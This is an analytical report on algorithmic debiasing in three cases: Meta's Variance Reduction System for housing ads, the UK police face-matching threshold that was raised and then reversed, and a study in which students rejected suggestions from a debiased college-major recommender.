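Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to equal numbers of men and women. Meta's software bids $10 and predicts that 1.2% of women and 0.9% of men will click, and the quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.012 + 0.01 = 0.13 for a woman and 10 × 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.10 for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.11 for everyone, women see the landlord's ad and men do not. In practice, predictions and rivals vary from person to person, so the skew would be partial. Rival bids can also cause a skew even if predicted click rates are equal. If shops pay more to reach women, the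 landlord's budget will buy more views by men.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), whose method Imana and colleagues build on, ran pairs of ads on Meta's platform with the same targeting and found that Meta's software skewed delivery by gender and race. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad, even when the advertiser cannot target by gender, age or zip code.

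### The settlement and its metric

ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing some of their ads. The federal housing department filed a complaint in 2018 that covered both these targeting options and the delivery of ads. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that it intentionally classified users by traits such as race and sex and that its algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

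The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The system compares this audience with the people who actually see the ad, by gender and by estimated race. It does so in impressions, where one impression is one display of an ad. A group's delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Then

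variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the two genders or over four racial categories (Black, Hispanic, White and other).

Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad with 40% of its impressions going to men and 60% to women, when the eligible ratio is 50/50. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move, in this case from women to men, to make the ratios match. For an ad with 1,000 impressions, that is 100 impressions. The metric is a form of demographic parity applied to impressions, with some tolerance.

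The parties agreed on what share of housing ads must stay within a variance of 10% and what share within 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) said in a letter to the court that these targets would rise in three stages. For gender, the share of larger ads within 10% had to reach 82.6% by April 2023 and 91.7% by December. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024, which come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as the outside reviewer.

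| Share of ads within the limit | Over 1,000 impressions: target | Achieved | 300 or more impressions: target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

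An ad can meet the 10% limit and still show a large disparity. The 40/60 ad just meets it, although men get only two thirds as many impressions as women and the ad would fail the 80% rule. The relative disparity can be even larger for small groups, because variance is measured in percentage points of the whole audience. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 12%, but an ad gives them 2% of its impressions and gives White users ten percentage points more than their eligible ratio. The ad's variance is 10%, so it passes, even though Black users get only a sixth of the impressions that the baseline would give them.

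The baseline also gives more weight to people who use the platforms heavily. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but last month each woman saw 300 ads and each man saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% for women. An ad shown equally to men and women then has a variance of 10%.

### Adjusting the bids

After an ad has reached a large enough group, VRS measures the ad's variance and starts changing its bids. A module that Meta trained on past data raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement to predict which change will reduce the variance. It does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Meta's engineers describe the module in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

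In the landlord's case, raising the bid for men from $10 to $12.50 increases the ad's total value to 12.5 × 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.1225, which beats the rival's 0.11, so men see the ad. Lowering the bid for women to $8 also closes the gap, but it does so by reducing the ad's value for women to 0.106, so the rival wins and nobody sees the landlord's ad. Meta does not tell advertisers which adjustments VRS makes or what they cost.

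Users report their gender, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race from surnames and zip codes using a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and assigns a race when the estimated probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the totals to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

Guidehouse used totals supplied by Meta to recalculate the variance of every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. It had no individual records, so it built artificial data to examine the earlier steps, such as sampling users and estimating their race. In that data, the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, and the privacy noise could raise the measured coverage under some conditions. Guidehouse considered the cut-off reasonable and concluded that neither issue undermined its finding of compliance.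 Its verification is therefore strong evidence that Meta's calculations were correct, but weaker evidence about the data behind them. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse also ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

### What an ad can do and still pass

Imana and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that shows a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each account for 100 views, so the gender variance is zero, but only one woman has learned about the home. They recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

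The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Since 19% of the larger ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could leave the biggest campaigns uncorrected. The researchers analyzed about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting the largest 19% of these ads would exempt 79% of the impressions, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. This assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and the researchers do not claim that Meta exploited the loophole. Guidehouse could check whether it did, because it already receives the number of impressions for each ad.

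*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers that draws on the same research, adds that the system ignores combinations of traits. In an audience with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, all equally active, half of an ad's impressions could go to Black women and half to White men. The variance would be zero for both gender and race, even though Black men and White women would never see the ad. The system also does not measure disability or national origin, both of which the Fair Housing Act protects.

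### Levelling down

The targets also permit levelling down, in which a gap closes only because the better-off group loses. The landlord's lower bid for women is an extreme case. The targets do not stop the total number of people who see housing ads from falling.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that this problem affects the whole field. Most fairness methods define unfairness as a gap between groups and try to shrink it while losing as little overall accuracy as possible. The gap shrinks whether the worse-off group's results improve or the better-off group's results get worse, and nothing in this formulation favours the improvement. The methods therefore default to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even when it benefits nobody. Philosophers have long objected that this view implies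 that making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in at least one respect. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but they find that researchers do not do the analysis needed to justify it. They propose minimum rates that a system must achieve for every group, so that developers have to improve results for any group that falls short.

For housing ads, such a rule could require that a minimum number of people in each group see an ad. Imana and colleagues suggest a weaker safeguard that would bar VRS from reducing an ad's total impressions.

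The harm from levelling down depends on what the ad offers. Only one household can rent a particular flat, so if fewer women see the ad, the men who see it face less competition and may benefit, even if no more men see it. A mortgage lender can usually serve every qualified applicant, so showing the ad to fewer women does not help men. The settlement covers both kinds of ad, since its definition of housing ads includes mortgages and homeowner's insurance.

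### Testing the system with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested what VRS does in practice by running the same ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. An advertiser turns it on by labelling an ad as housing. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so the researchers used other ads, which they could run with or without it. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs of runs.

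Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers built each audience of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so for the race tests the researchers took only Black voters from some media regions and only White voters from others, then inferred race from the region where each impression appeared.

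VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 race tests to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests without the system.

These variance figures rely partly on the assumption that VRS works. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS, which makes those ads look close to the target. However, their estimate of 42% Black and 58% White nearly matches the 43% and 57% they calculated separately from the number of voters Meta could match to accounts. The reduction in racial variance is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

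With VRS on, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These figures largely describe the same loss, because reaching 10% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

The researchers looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, which they expected to go mainly to Black women without correction. In four pairs, both compared groups saw the ad less with VRS on. In a fifth, one group lost substantial exposure without a matching gain for the other. Six small campaigns for one product cannot show how often this happens to housing ads, but they show that levelling down can occur on the live platform.

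The size of the loss is uncertain for housing too. To stop the two copies of each ad from bidding against each other, the researchers targeted them at separate audiences, so other advertisers' bids may have differed between the copies. The test also measures the effect of everything Meta does differently when an ad carries the housing label, which may include more than VRS. The appeal of an ad for golf or a hair product probably varies much more between groups than the appeal of an ad for a flat, so correcting its delivery may be unusually expensive.

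Neither Meta's compliance reports nor this test followed people after they saw an ad. Nobody has measured whether VRS led more Black families to view, rent or buy homes. Even equal impressions might not produce equal interest. In the landlord's example, 500 impressions among women and 500 among men would produce roughly six clicks from women and four or five from men, if Meta's predictions were right.

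### Splitting the budget

Making delivery fairer might unavoidably reduce reach to some extent. Imana and colleagues tested this by comparing VRS with a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS, again in 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more Black, White, male and female users in the great majority of comparisons, and it cost less per person reached. At least part of the loss under VRS therefore resulted from Meta's design. The comparison does not show that ads can be made fairer without losing reach or raising costs, because the researchers compared the split campaigns with VRS, not with uncorrected ads. They also caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so such a system might still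 need adjusting to meet the settlement's targets.

Landlords could not easily adopt the method because they rarely know the race of their audience, and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta could apply it for them, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. It also already offers tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget. Adding more traits would be harder because each one multiplies the number of separate campaigns.

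### After the settlement

Meta's obligation to run VRS ended with the settlement on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether the company has kept the system. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), the company's main public account of VRS, presents the system as part of a lasting commitment. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but that the company could not wait for consensus. In July 2026 the page carried no notice that VRS had ended, but this is weak evidence that the system continues, because Meta had last updated the page in December 2023.

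The official record is also limited. The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2025 case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. The settlement required a review every four months while it was in effect, but did not require anyone to publish the results.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in October 2023, so those ads give some idea of how it runs the system without a legal target. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under each label, on three audiences. With the housing label, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black, close to the estimated target of 42%. With the job and credit labels, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% for the ad with no label. This was only one ad, but the difference suggests that Meta held its voluntary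 version to a looser standard. Since June 2026 it has been free to do the same with housing ads.

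## Face matching by British police

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their national face-matching system made more mistakes with women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They greatly reduced the bias by changing one setting, but changed it back a month later because officers were getting too few leads. No order required them to keep the correction, unlike Meta, which had to keep correcting its housing ads for as long as its settlement lasted.

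### How a search works

The Police National Database pools records from forces across the United Kingdom, including about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can compare it with these images. This is retrospective facial recognition, as opposed to the live kind, in which cameras scan passers-by. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system describes about 25,000 such searches a month. A search has four steps:

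1. The software compares the suspect's picture with the stored images and gives each pair a similarity score.
2. It lists the most similar faces that score above a threshold.
3. A trained operator compares those faces with the picture by eye.
4. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Police rules treat the match as intelligence, not as evidence.

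The threshold determines which mistakes the software makes. Suppose the right man is in the database, but the CCTV picture is blurred and he scores only 0.75, while a stranger who looks like him scores 0.72. A threshold of 0.70 returns both men, 0.74 returns only the right one, and 0.80 returns nobody. Scores vary from search to search, so a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all strangers will also miss some of the right people.

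Small differences between groups in the false match rate per comparison become larger differences per search when the database is large. If f is the chance that a stranger's face scores above the threshold, and comparisons are independent, a search through N strangers returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. To keep that probability at 1% with 19 million images, f has to be about one in 1.9 billion. If f is ten times higher for one group, nearly 10% of searches for people in that group return at least one false match.

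Raising the threshold can remove most of this gap because it removes most of the false matches. ID Tech Wire reports that a test of NeoFace, a different program that London's police use with live cameras, produced one false match at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64. Some bias can remain at a high threshold because missed matches can still differ between groups.

### What the laboratory found

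The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), evaluates version 5.5 of the Cognitec software used to search the database. The report's main measure of false matches is the false positive rate, the share of searches that return somebody even though the person in the picture is not in the database.

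| Person in the picture | Searches returning a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The first three rates come from Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The rate for Black women comes from *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The rate for Black people is almost 140 times the rate for White people. Black women's rate is so far above the average for Black people that Black men's must be well below it.

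According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, analysts found these rates "at a lower setting", meaning a threshold that lets more faces through. For the setting police use, the Home Office said only that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did give a figure for the benefit, reporting that the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database.

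Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. Bias has also been found in software other than Cognitec's. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research showing that the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, published by Biometric Update, reports that Cognitec had released more accurate versions since the one police were using. A newer version could have reduced false matches while losing fewer true matches than a higher threshold alone would.

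### A correction that lasted a month

The policing minister told Parliament that the laboratory shared its initial findings with the Home Office in March 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the findings in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The council's own documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, record that the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, so it was debiasing in the strict sense.

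The change also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and in October the council reversed the change.

Ministers first heard about the bias that same month. The public did not hear until December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of it only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

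Meanwhile, police were using the system more. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a usable image. Police made more than 250,000 searches in 2024 and 291,341 in the year to March 2026.

### Lost leads

The police argued that fewer leads would mean more unsolved crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect typically took minutes with facial recognition and about fourteen days without it. In one of its cases, police searched CCTV images and arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He went to prison for life. If a higher threshold had kept him out of the search results, he could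 have attacked someone else.

The published figures give this argument some support. Suppose that live searches behaved like the laboratory's tests, and that everyone had the false positive rate of Black people in the table, 5.5%. Let d be the share of searches in which the suspect really is in the database. Then

0.99 × d + 0.055 × (1 − d) = 0.56

and d is about 54%. False matches for people outside the database would make up only 2.5 of the 56 percentage points. Most of the searches that stopped returning anything would therefore have been ones that had found the right person.

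But live searches may produce many more false matches than the tests did, because CCTV pictures are often poor and the national database is huge. In that case, many of the lost leads would have been worthless. The council could check this by counting how many of the lost matches had led officers to a confirmed identification. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe include the number of leads lost but not the number of suspects.

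Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, said the reversal raises the question of whether the tool "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He considers convenience a weak reason to override fundamental rights and doubts that a court would accept it. He adds that wrong matches waste police time.

The calculation above suggests that "convenience" understates what the police stood to lose. Fussey's question still matters, because the people who benefit from a low threshold are not the people who bear most of its errors. The police could also have tried a threshold between the old and new ones, reserved the low threshold for the most serious crimes, or pressed for newer software. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the threshold now in use, so outsiders cannot tell whether police adopted any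 compromise.

### What officers do with a match

The police also say in their defence that a person checks every match. The Home Office wrote in 2025 that the police were confident their training and procedures "protect the public from the identified bias". As of November that year, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database.

Careful checking would reduce the number of people wrongly investigated, but it would not necessarily reduce the disparity. Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. In 10,000 searches for women in each group who are not in the database, rates of 9.9% and 0.1% would mean false matches in 990 searches for Black women and 10 for White women. If officers catch 95% of the errors in both groups, about 50 remain for Black women and, on average,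 half of one for White women, so the ratio is unchanged. To shrink it, officers would have to be better at spotting false matches for Black women than for White women. Spotting them is hard for anyone, because the software has picked out the closest lookalikes from millions of faces.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published an inspection that tested the claim about human checks. According to CaraComp's summary, some officers placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches and did not check them enough. This contradicts any claim that police properly check every match, but the finding does not include a failure rate, so the checks may still work in most cases.

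The inspectorate also found that police did not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. This makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because forces can report only the errors they can trace. Being questioned after a false match is also a harm, and nobody knows how many people this has happened to. The government had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected people, but incomplete records make that difficult to establish.

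The data protection regulator's audits, published in August 2026, found mixed compliance across a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

According to the inspection, 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the brief correction. The increase is consistent with a low threshold, but the two figures may cover different sets of searches, and better pictures or a larger database could also raise the share.

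### The replacement and the new law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, and the laboratory has tested this algorithm too. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that, at some settings, the algorithm can search accurately with no significant difference in performance between demographic groups. If this result holds in live use, police will no longer have to choose between the old system's bias and losing many leads.

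However, the result applies only to particular settings, and the summary adds that police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs made that kind of decision in October 2024. In November 2026 the government went further than the test summary and described the algorithm as "without bias". The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to enter use during 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says it will be available to forces from 2027.

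That November 4 announcement also includes the government's plans for regulation. Police could use only technology that has passed rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for all forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

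None of this was law in November 2026. The details are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has yet to put before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed what they leave open, including what oversight will mean in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough resources.

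A testing requirement alone would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the test results when they lowered the threshold. To prevent a repeat, the code would have to bar police from changing the approved settings or require a new assessment whenever they do.

### Equal error rates, unequal numbers of errors

An algorithm with the same error rate for every group can still produce more false matches per person in one group than in another. The table uses an invented region with 900,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B. Every search is for someone who is not in the database, and 1% of searches return one wrong face, whichever group the suspect belongs to.

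| | Searches, A / B | False matches, A / B | Per 100,000 residents, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 9,000 / 1,000 | 90 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| B searched for three times as often per head | 9,000 / 3,000 | 90 / 30 | 10 / 30 |
| B held in the database three times as often per head | 10,800 / 1,200 | 90 / 30 | 10 / 30 |

The top two rows assume that the person wrongly matched belongs to the same group as the suspect, because software tends to confuse people who look alike. When police search for members of group B three times as often per head, each member has three times the risk of a false match.

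In the bottom row, police search for both groups equally often per head, and everyone in the database is equally likely to be falsely matched. The database holds 90,000 people from group A, a tenth of the group, and 30,000 from group B, almost a third. Group B therefore gets a quarter of the 120 false matches, though it is only a tenth of the population. Real searches lie between these two assumptions, and a group can be overexposed in both ways at once.

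Exposure does differ in practice. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports on a different kind of search, in which officers photograph someone with a phone and check the face against custody images and other databases. In 2025 ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers scanned, but about 7% of the area's population. Their scan rate per head was about 4.2 times (24/7 ÷ 76/93) that of everyone else. Even if error rates were equal, they would face about four times the risk of a false match.

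About 65 of the 271 people scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with the 19 expected from their share of the population. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be chance. The figures do not prove that officers chose unfairly, because suspects may differ from the general population. Ethnic minorities also made up 11% of arrests, and the same share of scans would have been about 30. Arrests are an imperfect comparison, however, because they also depend on whom officers stop. The force has acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and is reviewing its approach.

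Arrests also affect who is in the national database, because police take custody images of the people they detain. In South Wales, ethnic minorities make up 7% of the population and 11% of arrests, which is about 1.6 times as many arrests per head as everyone else. Police hold some custody images unlawfully. Computer Weekly reports that an official review put the number in the hundreds of thousands, while Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated in 2023 that it was probably several million. The inspectorate found in 2026 that forces were still keeping images they should have deleted. Deleting them would spare the people pictured the risk of a false match under either algorithm, at any threshold.

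## A college-major recommender with the gender bias removed

British police chiefs undid a correction because it gave their officers fewer leads. Even when an organisation keeps a correction, people can reject the corrected system's advice. In *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a system that suggests college majors, removed gender bias from it, and asked students whether they would consider its suggestions. These students accepted fewer suggestions than students who used a deliberately gendered version. The researchers conclude that debiasing an AI system may fail unless people's own biases change too. Their data are much stronger evidence for the drop in acceptance than for this explanation of it.

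### From likes to a gender direction

A recommender system infers what someone may want from the choices of similar people. This one learned from 16,619 Facebook users who had declared a major and had also "liked" pages about books, bands, brands and so on, about 140,000 different pages in all. Users typed in their own majors, so the data were noisy (one declared subject was Defense Against the Dark Arts). After the researchers removed the rarest entries, 1,380 majors remained. The system works in three steps:

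1. It gives each user and each page a vector, here a list of 100 numbers.
2. A neural network takes a user's vector and a page's vector and predicts whether that user likes that page. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit the data, so users with similar likes end up with similar vectors.
3. A simpler model, a logistic regression, uses a person's vector to score every major. The system recommends the three with the highest scores.

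Nobody tells the neural network a user's gender, but many likes correlate with gender, so the vectors contain it anyway. To remove it, the researchers average the vectors of all the women and of all the men. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction:

v = (average woman − average man) / ‖average woman − average man‖

They then take a user's vector p and subtract its projection on v, which is the part of p that points along the gender direction:

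p′ = p − (p · v) v

As an invented example, suppose each user's vector has two numbers instead of 100. The average woman is at (4, 3) and the average man is at (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). For a user at (2, 1), p · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the debiased vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation moves both the average woman and the average man to (1.12, −0.84).

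This step always makes the average vectors for women and men the same, which deleting a gender column from the data would not guarantee. Only the averages have to match, so a model could still partly tell the two groups apart if women's vectors were more spread out than men's in some other direction.

### The test on stored data

The researchers compared the debiased system with a "gender-aware" one, which skips the projection and learns only from people of the user's gender, so a woman gets suggestions based on what other women studied. This baseline is more gendered than an ordinary recommender, which would learn from everyone.

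For each major, they calculated the average score it received from women's vectors and from men's, and took the absolute difference. They measured unfairness as the average of these differences over all majors, which is a form of demographic parity for scores. They measured accuracy with NDCG, a standard ranking measure. A user counts as 1 if their real major comes first in the list, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it is missing. The last column of the table gives the score that a random ordering of the 1,380 majors would get if each user had one major.

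| | Gender-aware | Debiased | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness, 2021 study | 1.1445 | 1.1188 | |
| Unfairness, journal version | 1.4524 | 1.1888 | |
| Accuracy in top 3, 2021 study | 0.0009 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy in top 3, journal version | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy in top 20, journal version | 0.0065 | 0.0089 | 0.0051 |

The researchers call this "fairness for free" because unfairness fell and accuracy rose slightly. But the gender-aware system predicted people's majors hardly better than chance, and the debiased one did not do much better, so their similar accuracy means little.

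Unfairness fell by only 2% in the original study and by 18% in the journal version, which averages the results over 25 random divisions of the data. It is unclear what either figure means for a student. The scores cannot be probabilities, because two average probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. They also cannot be simple weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, because the projection would have made such sums almost equal for men and women. The paper does not explain the large gap that remains.

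When students later used the two systems, the gender-aware one recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The debiased system recommended computer science to men and women about equally often (4.8% and 4.1% of suggestions). The unfairness measure, calculated on the suggestions students actually received, was 38% lower for the debiased system, so the debiasing noticeably changed the advice.

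### What 202 students accepted

The researchers recruited 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and randomly assigned nearly all of them to one of the two systems. The few who did not identify as male or female always got the debiased one. Many students did not use Facebook, so each student rated 48 well-known items instead, and the system built a vector from those ratings. It then suggested three majors, and the student said whether they would consider each as a possible future career. The researchers counted a yes as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and a no as 0.

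Mean acceptance was 0.372 for the gender-aware system and 0.279 for the debiased one, a statistically significant difference. Students also rated their willingness to use the system again lower for the debiased version, at 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.47, though that gap could be due to chance. Such reluctance could matter a great deal for a tool that people are free to ignore, such as Airbnb's race-blind pricing tool.

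To explain the lower acceptance, the researchers asked students whether they saw each suggested major as male-dominated or female-dominated. They call a match between this answer and the student's own gender "perceived gender conformity". Mean acceptance was 0.364 for majors that students associated with their own gender and 0.23 for those they associated with the other. It was 0.342 for the rest, mainly majors where the student did not know which gender dominated. Relative to this last group, a mismatch lowered acceptance much more than a match raised it.

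The journal version adds that this pattern came almost entirely from men. Their acceptance was 0.467 for majors they saw as male-dominated and 0.145 for majors they saw as female-dominated, whereas women accepted both at similar rates.

### How much of the drop gender explains

*When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* presents aversion to majors dominated by the other gender as one of the main reasons why students liked the debiased system less. Its own figures allow a rough check. Such majors made up 25% of the debiased system's suggestions and 15% of the gender-aware system's. Moving 10% of suggestions from majors that match a student's gender to majors that do not should lower mean acceptance by

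0.10 × (0.364 − 0.23) = 0.013

The actual drop was 0.093, so this accounts for about a seventh of it. If every student had been as averse as the men, the figure would be 0.10 × (0.467 − 0.145) = 0.032, or about a third of the drop. The calculation is approximate because the published rates combine both systems, but it suggests that most of the drop had some other cause.

One possible reason students turned down the debiased system's suggestions is that more of the suggested majors were obscure. The logistic regression scores a major by adding a constant for that major, which is higher for common majors, to a term for how well the major fits the user's vector. The researchers dropped the constant from the debiased system to remove what they call popularity bias. Suppose psychology has a constant of 3 and a fit of 1 for some student, and puppetry has a constant of −1 and a fit of 1.5. Psychology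 scores higher with the constants, by 4 to 0.5, but puppetry scores higher without them, by 1.5 to 1.

The journal version does not resolve this. It lists the training data and the projection as the "only differences" between the systems, but the method it describes still drops the constant. A third system that used the projection but kept the constant would have separated the effect of the projection from the effect of dropping the constant.

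Most of the students had also already made up their minds. In the 2021 study, only 18.3% said they were open to suggestions about their major, which the researchers called a significant limitation. The journal version omits this figure, although it uses the same sample, a quarter of whom were graduate students. Having settled students in both groups doesn't by itself explain why one system did worse, but it changes what acceptance measures. A man already training as an engineer may accept computer science and reject nursing because only the first is close to his field, which would look like an aversion to female-dominated majors. The analysis adjusted for age, gender and year of study, but not for the student's current major.

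Debiasing may also have widened students' choices despite the lower acceptance rate. Out of 100 suggestions, the debiased system made 25 that crossed gender lines and the gender-aware system made 15. If students accepted these at the same rate of 0.23, they would accept about 5.8 and 3.5 of them. The debiased system would produce fewer such acceptances only if its acceptance rate for these majors were less than 60% of the other system's. Women in the study were willing to consider male-dominated fields, and only the debiased system suggested computer science to them, so it could have been less popular overall and still have led more women to consider computing. However, students who consider a major in a ten-minute survey may not enroll in it, and the study did not follow their later choices.

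### Whether to nudge a student who says no

Wang and colleagues suggest that designers look for ways to "nudge" users into accepting debiased advice, which means steering them without removing any option. Whether nudging is justified depends on why the student declined the advice.

The student may be acting on a stereotype. The researchers favour this reading and cite work in which even kindergarten girls mostly chose careers such as teaching and nursing. Very few of their own participants admitted to a bias, but people tend to under-report views they think others will disapprove of. If a stereotype has left a student with a false belief, such as that women are worse at programming, correcting the belief helps her get what she wants, so a nudge that consists of accurate information is easy to defend in this case.

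But she may also expect to be treated badly. The researchers acknowledge that an unbiased person might avoid a field where they foresee discrimination. If she is right, declining is sensible, and a successful nudge would improve the field's gender balance but leave her worse off. Removing that discrimination is up to universities and employers. A recommender designed to serve her interests would show her information about pay gaps and working conditions, even if that made her less likely to accept its recommendation.

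Or she may prefer another subject. Society may have shaped that preference, as it shapes nearly all preferences, including those nobody wants to correct. A recommender also cannot determine from a refusal which of these reasons led to it, which is a good argument against pressing someone who has seen an option and rejected it.

It is a weaker argument against debiasing, because any list of three majors steers people. The gender-aware system steered women away from computer science by never listing it. Showing men and women with similar interests the same options leaves the decision to them and is easier to justify than trying to change their answers.

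Nudges can also have opposite effects on men and women. The researchers suspect that women were open to male-dominated careers because these often offer higher pay and status. Men may turn down nursing for the same reason, so advertising salaries could draw women into engineering while pushing men further away from nursing.

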